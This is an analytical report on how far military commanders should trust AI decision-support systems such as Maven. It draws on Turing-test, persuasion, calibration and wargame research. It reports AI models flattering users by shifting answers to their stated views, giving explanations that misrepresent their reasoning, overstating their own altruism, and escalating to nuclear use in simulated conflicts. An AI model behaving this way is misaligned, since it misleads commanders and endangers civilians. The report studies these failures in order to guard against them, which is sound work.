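# How far should commanders trust an AI adviser? The ethics of human-machine teams in military decisions

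## What is a human-machine team in military decision-making?

A human-machine team is one or more people and an AI system working together on a task. Commanders have used mathematical models for decades to forecast weather, match weapons to targets and simulate campaigns, and most of the AI now in headquarters does similar work. These decision-support systems give information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as an analyst watching drone video, a staff officer drafting a plan or the commander who orders a strike.

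In a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) divide a human-machine team into four elements: the humans, the machine, the interactions between them, and the interface, meaning the displays and controls they interact through. In the report, *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, they also urge the Pentagon to extend the term "human-machine team" beyond robots and drones to software with no physical form, which would include an AI adviser. The interface is easy to overlook, but the same analyst and algorithm make a rather different team if she has an empty box in which to type what she sees instead of an "accept" button.

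### One decision, step by step

The main example in late 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and develop targets. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computers sort through drone video. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 people now use it, up from about 50,000 in January.

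Suppose one of those users has to deal with a mobile missile launcher parked under trees beside a road. The first step is collection, which produces far more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Maven puts such streams onto one map. At US Central Command in 2024, it drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, says that before this technology his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

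Next, computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, finds the launcher and labels it. A yellow outline appears around it on the analyst's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. This is the easiest advice in the chain to check, because she can look at the picture herself.

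She then wants to know what the launcher is doing there. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to interpret and produce ordinary language, can summarise the week's reports about that road or find a pattern in thousands of earlier detections. A summary is harder to check than a label, because she would have to read the reports it was meant to save her from reading.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using Maven with a language model to generate lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Any such ranking depends on some view of the campaign, so an officer who works down the list in the order given accepts that view, perhaps without noticing.

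The next step is to propose a course of action, a plan for achieving the objective, which staffs usually compare with alternatives. Maven's recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. A commander may also ask an AI assistant in ordinary language what else is near the road, which option keeps the most aircraft in reserve, or what the enemy will do next.

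In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) divide the proposed uses of military AI into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and they are most wary of prediction. They argue that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do next is irreducible, just as no amount of data will settle what an opponent plays in the next round of rock, paper, scissors. They ask for extra scrutiny of any forecast that does not rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, which would include forecasts of a political uprising but not of where a ballistic missile will land.

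Finally, someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. If the strike goes ahead, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, and the chain starts again.

An error early in this chain carries through to the later steps. If the "launcher" is really a crane, the summary, the ranking and the plan may each be done competently but for the wrong object, and a commander who examines only the plan will find nothing wrong with it. Old data can do the same damage with or without AI. Klare reports that a failure to update maps is the most likely cause of the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

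### Adviser or weapon?

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets on its own. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses two that the United States has been developing: an aerial drone that launches from the side of a ship, and a jet ski fitted with weapons and autonomous software. An AI adviser's output remains a proposal until a person acts on it. Palantir relies on this difference when it says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

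Soldiers and lawyers call a person "in the loop" if nothing happens until that person initiates the action. They call a person "on the loop" if the machine proceeds by itself while the person monitors it and can step in.

Even when an AI only advises, a human may not be in the loop at every step of a decision. A person can initiate some steps while only monitoring others. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, says that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human took part. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. Her counts date from 2023 and 2024, so today's may well differ. The commander still made the final decision to strike. But Manson points out that Pentagon policy does not promise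 a human in the loop. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which to her suggests supervision.

Kraus (2026) concludes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven shrinks the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's early use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system. For this report, that description goes too far, because as long as somebody can refuse a recommendation, it makes sense to ask whether they should have. But the power to refuse is little use to an operator who has neither the time nor the grounds to use it, so the speed of these systems matters a great deal.

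### How many targets a day?

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon integrated language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The models included Claude, made by Anthropic.

CSIS cites a similar claim from her book, where an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. The ratio is the same in both accounts, so they may repeat a single claim. The agency was also the part of the government that produced Maven's computer-vision models, so it had a stake in at least the tenfold figure.

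The 5,000 figure can be compared with the number of strikes in the war with Iran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. CSIS puts the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, and Manson herself cautions that this pace need not be due to AI. These totals neither confirm nor refute the 5,000 figure, which is a claim about the capacity to process targets. Forces can process more targets than they strike, because shortages of aircraft and munitions limit strikes long before software does.

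In her conversation with Bateman, Manson says that the language models speed up the processes around detection that allow a quick decision, though the models do not appear to find the targets themselves. A former chief technology officer for Maven told her that they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which is much closer to a human adviser's work than drawing boxes on video.

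Faster targeting could leave the people who approve targets little time to consider each one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. If those 20 people worked twelve-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get a little over fourteen minutes of one person's attention. At 5,000 targets a day, each would get just under three. This arithmetic combines figures from different settings and does not describe the staffing of the Iran campaign. Three minutes may be plenty for a tank in an empty desert, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for a building in a city.

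None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate. Without one, nobody can say how much checking the system needs.

### Too much trust, too little, and the right amount

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Researchers have several terms for what may be happening here, and for its opposite.

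*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. For example, an analyst might confirm that a vehicle is a launcher because the machine labelled it one, when she would otherwise have called it a fuel truck. The term also covers cases where she overlooks a launcher in plain view because the machine did not mark it.

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. After four hundred correct labels, the analyst glances at the next one for half a second. That label may well be correct too, so complacency can go on for a long time before it does any harm.

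*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a staff officer might abandon a route planner after it sends one convoy to a closed bridge, and go back to planning by hand, although he makes that kind of mistake more often than the planner does.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current situation. Manson says that early in the Ukraine war, the American algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. An analyst with calibrated trust would have checked every label at that stage, and could reasonably have checked fewer once retraining had worked.

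All four definitions depend on how good the machine actually is, so behaviour alone never settles which of them applies. When special operators in Somalia first received Maven's algorithms in 2017, they found them useless and disconnected them. Kraus notes that the detections were wrong more than half the time even after the operators had begun to find some use for them, so disconnecting them was probably sound judgement rather than aversion. Similarly, the artilleryman's quick clicking was defensible if nearly all the targets he accepted were valid, but we do not know from his story what share were.

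### Relying on a tool, trusting a partner

Reliance means acting on the AI's output, whatever the operator feels about it. An officer may use a planning tool every day under orders while thinking it works badly, or admire a tool and never act on its output. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted recommendations therefore measure different things, and each is weak evidence of what the other measures.

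Trusting a person can involve more than predicting how well they will perform. A gunner relies on his rangefinder, and if it fails he is annoyed and replaces it. If a fellow soldier promised to check the coordinates and did not bother, the gunner feels let down, because he expected some goodwill from her. He expected her to care whether the round hit a house and to raise problems he had not thought to ask about. A rangefinder has no goodwill, and it is at best unclear whether a conversational AI has any. An operator who expects goodwill from the AI is relying on a safeguard that may not exist.

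This is why "teammate" is a disputed word for a machine. Nurkin and Siegel use it freely, and write that operators need to develop trust in their "AI teammates" if the military is to benefit. There is a decent case for talking about teams, because it directs attention to the combined result. Probasco and colleagues, who are more sceptical, also want commanders to consider the human and the machine as a single system with its own limits. Nurkin and Siegel's four-part definition doesn't require any goodwill from the machine, so one can accept all of it and still think "teammate" is the wrong name for the software.

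Early demonstrations of language-model products offered something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which would identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to an unmanned vehicle. Probasco and colleagues worry that an interface in ordinary language encourages operators to think of such a system as like a human companion. Operators are then likely to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on, much as they might ask a capable colleague to help with something slightly outside her job. That is often reasonable with a colleague, since people's general competence tends to carry over and she can say that she is out of her depth. But an operator can infer very little about how well a system forecasts enemy intentions from its good record at labelling vehicles.

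Even if thorough testing shows that an AI adviser performs about as well as a competent officer on a given task, people may disagree about whether a commander should trust it nearly as much. One view is that she should, because the people under the bombs and the soldiers sent forward need the advice to be right, and rejecting good advice because it came from a machine gets some of them killed. The opposing view is that a commander trusts her intelligence officer for more than his record. She also expects that he will admit when he is guessing, object to a strike he believes is unlawful, and have to answer for a careless report. Test scores don't directly measure any of this. The disagreement is about whether an AI adviser needs some substitute for those assurances or whether a good enough record is sufficient.

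## Does fluent conversation show that an AI adviser can be trusted?

An officer who talks with an AI adviser for ten minutes and finds it quick, articulate and well informed will probably think better of its judgement. With a human colleague that would be a fair inference, up to a point, because people who can talk fluently about air defence have usually spent years working on it. Whether it is also fair with a machine depends on what a machine's fluency is evidence of. The best-known attempt to use conversation as evidence about machines is the Turing test.

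### What the imitation game tests

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

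In the usual modern version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, both claim to be human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the five-minute limit and 70 percent figure people often attach to the test come from a separate prediction Turing made about the machines of around the year 2000.

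In Turing's imitation game, the machine takes the part of a man who wins by convincing an interrogator that he is a woman. When the interrogator asks about his hair, the man describes a woman's style. The woman's best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help her, since the man can type the same words. An analyst has the same problem as the interrogator if she has only the text of an AI's assessment to go on.

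The game also leaves out most of what makes advice good or bad. Nobody acts on the answers or checks whether they are true.

### What happened when machines passed

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the modern version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI, and then judged which one was the human. The researchers told some of the language models to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were not just guessing, they also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and a newer model, GPT-5.

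| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

If interrogators judge the machine to be the human 50 percent of the time, they cannot tell it from the person. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona more than 50 percent of the time, which means they chose it more often than the actual human.

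GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to adopt an introverted persona and use slang. These instructions changed how the model wrote without adding to what it knew about the world, so it is hard to see how they could have had that effect if the test measured sound judgement. Interrogators also rarely tried to measure judgement. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. Those who said they chose a witness as the human because it lacked knowledge that any AI should have were among the most likely to be right. Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

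Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English, but it passed. In 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small, and by a rough calculation the result is compatible with judges being right in over 60 percent of games.

The prompt is the more telling part of the Finnish study. The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, and the stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful". The instructions allowed for forgotten details and evasive replies and ruled out overly balanced and analytical argument, so a staff officer who followed them would be a poor adviser.

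Still, passing takes some competence. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss it as surface mimicry underestimate how much a person has to know to talk like a member of a group. To pass as an artillery officer among real ones, an AI would need to know a lot about artillery. But in an earlier test among rock climbers, which they cite, the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Even a perfect pass would show only that the AI talks as artillery officers do, including when they are wrong.

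### Confidence, agreement and persuasion

A confident tone is one reason people trust fluent advice more than they should. Probabilities are *calibrated* if claims rated 70 percent likely turn out to be true about 70 percent of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that language models gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among explicit options, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that the later stages of GPT-4's training made its calibration worse.

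A model's well-calibrated probabilities don't help a reader who never sees them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) illustrates this with trivia questions. If a model assigns a 70 percent probability to each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it states all 100 without qualification, a reader who believes them will be wrong 30 times without knowing which 30. If the model marked its doubtful answers, she could check those first.

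Readers do not seem to correct for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Their judgements matched the actual accuracy much less well than the models' internal probabilities did, and much of the error came from high confidence in answers that were often wrong. A human-like presentation may add to the effect. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024), an article on military human-machine teams, cites studies in which digital assistants with human-like features seemed more intelligent and credible than plainer ones.

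People may also trust an adviser because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's stated view. Suppose an analyst thinks a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a crane. She types that it looks like a launcher, and the AI agrees. If it agrees with users 90 percent of the time when they are right and 10 percent when they are wrong, she should now be 90 percent sure it is a launcher. If it agrees 90 percent of the time when they are right and 60 percent when they are wrong, she should be only 60 percent sure. She can't tell from the reply alone which case she is in, because the wording could be identical in both.

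These rates are invented, but an armed force could measure the real ones by giving the adviser the same evidence with opposite opinions attached and counting how often its answer changes. In the Finnish prompt, the model listed "continual friendly validation" among the habits to avoid in order to pass as human, which is a small hint that the problem is real. But this is only a model's description of how chatbots write, and it doesn't show how often an adviser would change its answer to match a commander's view.

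The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

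The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It averaged 294 words per message, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared, even though participants now rated it as more human-like. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 percent. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

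Commanders normally want a dense factual briefing from an adviser, but such a briefing could persuade them without flattery or trickery. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including some with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, which suggest that AI persuades people mainly through facts and evidence. An analyst with three minutes per target who received 37 claims about one would have about five seconds to check each claim.

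These results may not apply directly in a military headquarters. The AI was instructed to persuade, and the participants were members of the public discussing policy, whereas an analyst can look things up and has a professional duty to do so. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though it was still 5.4 points. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a commander might order a strike the same day. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and a persuasive adviser that is nearly always right would be useful. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive.

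### Does it help to question the adviser?

Although fluency looks like a liability so far, conversation lets the operator question an assessment, whereas she can only accept or reject a label on a screen. She can ask the adviser what else the vehicle might be, which report the assessment depends on, or what a crane would look like from the same angle. The last answer may give her something to look for in the image. Jones and Bergen see a similar advantage in the Turing test, where an interrogator can follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed exam does not allow.

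Questioning an AI helps more when the questioner knows what to ask. In the Finnish experiment, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of their assessments, and only 2 of those were correct. Judges who probed the known limits of language models did better. In the American experiments, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, while questions about human experiences were among the least useful. An analyst who questions an AI as she would a colleague may be asking for the kind of answer it produces most easily, whether or not its assessment is sound.

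When a commander asks an AI adviser to explain a judgement, the explanation may not describe what produced that judgement. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation will match whatever produced the original answer. In a system like Maven, which combines several models, one model may label a vehicle and another may write the explanation.

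*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that models describe themselves inaccurately. It compared how altruistic models claimed to be with how altruistically they behaved in tests. The claims exceeded the behaviour by 11.9 percentage points on average, and 75 percent of the models overstated their altruism. Because the study examined a general trait rather than the reasons models give for particular answers, it should only slightly lower an analyst's confidence in those reasons.

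*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a more direct test for models that take both images and text. The researchers give the model part of the evidence and ask it to answer, to say whether the evidence is sufficient, and to predict what its answer would be with the rest. They then supply the rest. If the model rated the evidence as sufficient but its answer changes, they call this a "silent sufficiency failure", because the user had no warning that the evidence was incomplete. A model that always predicts no change will look good whenever the extra evidence makes no difference, so the informative cases are those where it does. An intelligence unit could run the same test on old cases by giving the model the satellite image first and the radio intercepts second.

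Even an unfaithful reason can be useful. If the AI cites a launch rail on the back of the vehicle, the analyst can look for the rail, and finding it is evidence of a launcher whatever produced the label. People also give reasons that had little to do with how they made up their minds, and we still learn from checking them. But suppose the label came from the trees, because most launchers in the training images were parked under trees. The rail would still confirm this label, but the system could later mislabel a milk tanker in an orchard as a launcher. Checking a stated reason can therefore support one judgement while telling the analyst very little about when to trust the next.

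### One assessment in three forms

Suppose the analyst receives one of these three messages about the vehicle by the road. The first is a bare probability:

> Missile launcher: 70%.

The second is fluent prose:

> The vehicle is a mobile missile launcher. Its dimensions match the type, and local reports say a support truck arrived overnight, which indicates preparation for a launch.

The third adds sources and a confidence level:

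> The vehicle is probably a mobile missile launcher (70%). Its length in the 06:40 satellite image matches that type, but trees hide the rear, and a mobile crane would look similar. Two reports mention a support truck, but both come from the same informant. Confidence in the estimate is low because it rests on one image and one informant.

The bare number lets her unit check the system over time. If someone records what the vehicles turned out to be, the unit can see whether about seven in ten of the vehicles rated 70 percent likely to be launchers were launchers. But the number gives her almost no help with today's vehicle. If she knows that a construction firm is working nearby, she cannot tell whether the 70 percent already accounts for that.

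The fluent version reads best, and she can check some of it by measuring the vehicle and looking for the reports. But it hides the system's uncertainty. The same sentences could accompany a probability of 70 percent or 99 percent, so nobody can later check whether that uncertainty was justified. The phrase "local reports" also suggests independent confirmation, although there is only one informant.

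With the third version she can open the image, see how much the trees hide, and count the two reports as one. Her unit can still score the 70 percent against outcomes. The confidence level measures how solid the basis for that number is. We can be very confident, for example, that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Low confidence in the 70 percent means that one more image could change it a lot.

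The third version can still mislead her. The AI may have misread the image or left out a report that mentions a crane, and checking the listed sources would not reveal the omission. References also make an assessment look more reliable even when nobody opens them. If she has three minutes, she should probably use them to check the image, since whether the vehicle is a crane matters far more than whether a truck arrived.

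## How is an AI's judgement compared with an officer's?

An analyst who checks one assessment learns about one vehicle. An armed force deciding how far its officers should rely on an AI adviser also needs to compare the adviser's record with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. Writers on military robots have argued about such comparisons for years, and their best-known standard is the Arkin test.

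### The Arkin test

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that a military machine need not be perfect as long as it behaves better than human soldiers. The philosopher George Lucas turned this idea into a test and named it after Arkin. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) asks that autonomous systems demonstrably meet or exceed the benchmarks set by humans "performing similar tasks under similar circumstances". He limits the test to compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and says that passing it would not show moral judgement, although people often take it to cover ethics as well.

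Lucas compares the Arkin test to Turing's, since both use human behaviour as the benchmark. The Arkin test is more useful for judging an adviser because it measures what the machine does. Arkin had weapons in mind, but the standard can be applied to advisers fairly easily. An adviser passes if the strikes it recommends are lawful at least as often as those a human staff would recommend.

Arkin bases his case on how badly people behave in war. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he writes that soldiers' average compliance with humanitarian law "leaves much to be desired". *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* adds that machines feel no fear, hunger, fatigue or anger over a friend's death, and that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt because it doesn't need to protect its own life. This last advantage does not apply to an AI adviser, because the missile still hits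 someone if the AI wrongly advises against striking the launcher.

The result of an Arkin test also depends heavily on which humans the machine is compared with. If the benchmark is the average soldier, a machine that barely passes would make the most careful units worse. A fairer benchmark is the record of the particular people whose work the machine would replace or influence, when they use the tools they already have.

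The comparison also depends on how tired the people are. An analyst at the end of a twelve-hour shift will miss things she would catch in the morning. If wars are mostly fought by tired people, it is reasonable to test the machine against tired people. But an army could also hire more analysts and let them sleep, so beating an exhausted analyst does not prove that the machine is the best remedy for fatigue.

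Average error rates also hide how serious each error is. Suppose officers get 40 of 1,000 targets wrong, and each time they destroy an abandoned truck. A machine gets only 20 wrong, but two of the 20 are hospitals. Few people would choose the machine, even though it makes half as many errors.

Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. If a system makes a grave error with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing no grave errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 cases without a grave error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would still produce a grave error about every three days at the pace of the Iran campaign, which was roughly 340 strikes a day.

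Machine errors may also be less independent of one another than human errors. An analyst who tends to mistake cranes for launchers probably has a colleague who doesn't. But if a piece of software makes that mistake, everyone who uses it gets the same error, including people at other headquarters.

### Prediction and judgement

The Arkin test assumes that testers can tell a good decision from a bad one. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why this is sometimes hard. Recent AI is good at *prediction*, which means inferring something unknown from data. People need *judgement* to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and what to do about them, and judgement depends on values as well as facts. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines could replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant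 data is plentiful, but they think such problems are rare in war.

Take the vehicle by the road, which the AI rates 70 percent likely to be a launcher. Let *B* stand for the good done by destroying a launcher and *C* for the harm done by destroying a crane and killing its driver. On a simple expected-value calculation, a strike does more good than harm if the probability of a launcher exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). A commander who thinks the two equally weighty has a threshold of 50 percent and would strike. One who thinks the harm three times as weighty has a threshold of 75 percent and would wait. More images could move the 70 percent up or down, but they would not tell either commander how much the driver's life should count. (The law adds duties that the calculation ignores, such as taking feasible precautions to verify the target.)

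This division of labour doesn't hold for software. An AI that recommends a strike has in effect applied some threshold, even if nobody chose it. Testers can check its 70 percent estimates against outcomes, but to assess the threshold they have to find out what it is and then judge whether it is acceptable.

### Tanks, weapons and plans

Recognising objects is mostly prediction, so it should be the easiest part of an adviser's work to compare with a human's. The best-known public figures come from early 2024, when Manson reported for Bloomberg that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and below 30 percent in snow. The software has changed since then, and comparable newer figures are hard to find in public. The 2024 figures also leave out how often the analysts and Maven mistook something else for a tank,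 an error that could get the people in a misidentified vehicle killed.

The US Air Force has published more about planning. In 2025, it ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which companies built software and tried it alongside military crews. In the second experiment, the task was to choose the best weapon to use against a known target. In the third, it was to develop whole courses of action, such as a plan to protect a drifting Navy ship.

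| | DASH-2: choose a weapon | DASH-3: plan a course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes |
| Machine time | about 8 seconds | under 1 minute |
| Quality of human answers | roughly equal to the machines' | 48% viable |
| Quality of machine answers | roughly equal to the humans' | 97% viable (best tool) |

The machines are clearly fast. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read.

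The quality of the machines' plans is less clear. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the team running the experiments, gave a less favourable account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of one that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Both accounts can be true, since software can match human accuracy overall while making mistakes that an experienced officer wouldn't.

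The DASH-3 result compares the best tool's score, 97 percent, with typical human performance, 48 percent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. Seven teams took part, and setting the best result against a typical one makes this a less clear win for the machine than it looks.

The test conditions also put the humans at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, much of which the humans forgot or misremembered when they needed it. The company behind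 the best tool, meanwhile, had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative sections so that its software could process them.

Weather is a particular worry because cloud exposed the bad plan in DASH-2. The DASH simulations could not fully include weather, so in DASH-3 the staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. A score of 97 percent under those conditions is weak evidence that anybody has fixed the problem with infrared weapons.

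DASH-3 is decent evidence that software can beat stressed people at turning a tidy briefing on an unfamiliar problem into workable options. That situation may be quite common in war, so the result matters. But DASH-3 is much weaker evidence that the software would beat a practised joint staff working from its own data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

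### Tasks with no agreed answer

A viable plan can still be a poor one, and good officers often disagree about which of several viable plans is best. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, faced the same problem in medicine. A medic with two casualties and enough blood for one may have to choose between the patient who is more badly hurt and the one who is more likely to live, and experienced medics make different choices.

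DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, uses such triage decisions to look for another standard of comparison. Researchers try to measure the attributes that guide trusted human decision-makers and build algorithms that match those attributes. Evaluators then show triage professionals a set of decisions, without revealing whether a human or an algorithm made them, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

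This replaces the question of whether a decision was right with whether a competent person would delegate it, which seems sensible when nobody can say what the right decision was. But professionals may be happy to delegate to an algorithm that shares their blind spots. The problem of choosing a human baseline also remains, because somebody must decide whose attributes the algorithm should match.

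Another approach is to break a good answer into parts that experts can mark separately. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff reads everything it has and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. In one crisis, US forces must protect Cuban civilians now while planning for possible regime change later. A good brief points out the tension between these tasks and keeps them separate.

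The best of twenty language models got 62 percent of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a planning judgement that no document contained. The models were good at listing the limits on an operation (72 percent) and poor at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 percent).

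About 60 percent of the missed requirements were plain omissions, and under 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. A commander who checks such a brief for false statements will therefore overlook most of its faults. The briefs also contained about four mistakes each from the experts' list of wrong moves, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as confirmed.

MA-Bench includes no briefs written by humans, so nobody knows whether 62 percent is better or worse than an officer would score. A real staff limited to the same 3,000 words might also leave out a third of what the experts wanted. When four qualified planners marked a sample of the items, their agreement was moderate, with a *kappa* of 0.42. Kappa is 0 when markers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If the planners would agree half the time by chance, 0.42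 means they agreed about 71 percent of the time. Part of any gap between a model's score and a perfect score may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts.

Measuring work can also distort it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors treated the body count as a measure of progress. In a later study he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. A company that wins contracts based on the share of its plans rated "viable" has a similar incentive to produce plans that look viable to evaluators.

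### Wargames

Wargames give researchers some evidence of how models and people weigh restraint, victory and human life in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run countries in simulated conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. The 2024 study had no human players, so it could not show whether officers would have escalated less.

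For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and gave them, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president over two moves and could choose from 21 actions. Three language models then simulated similar teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

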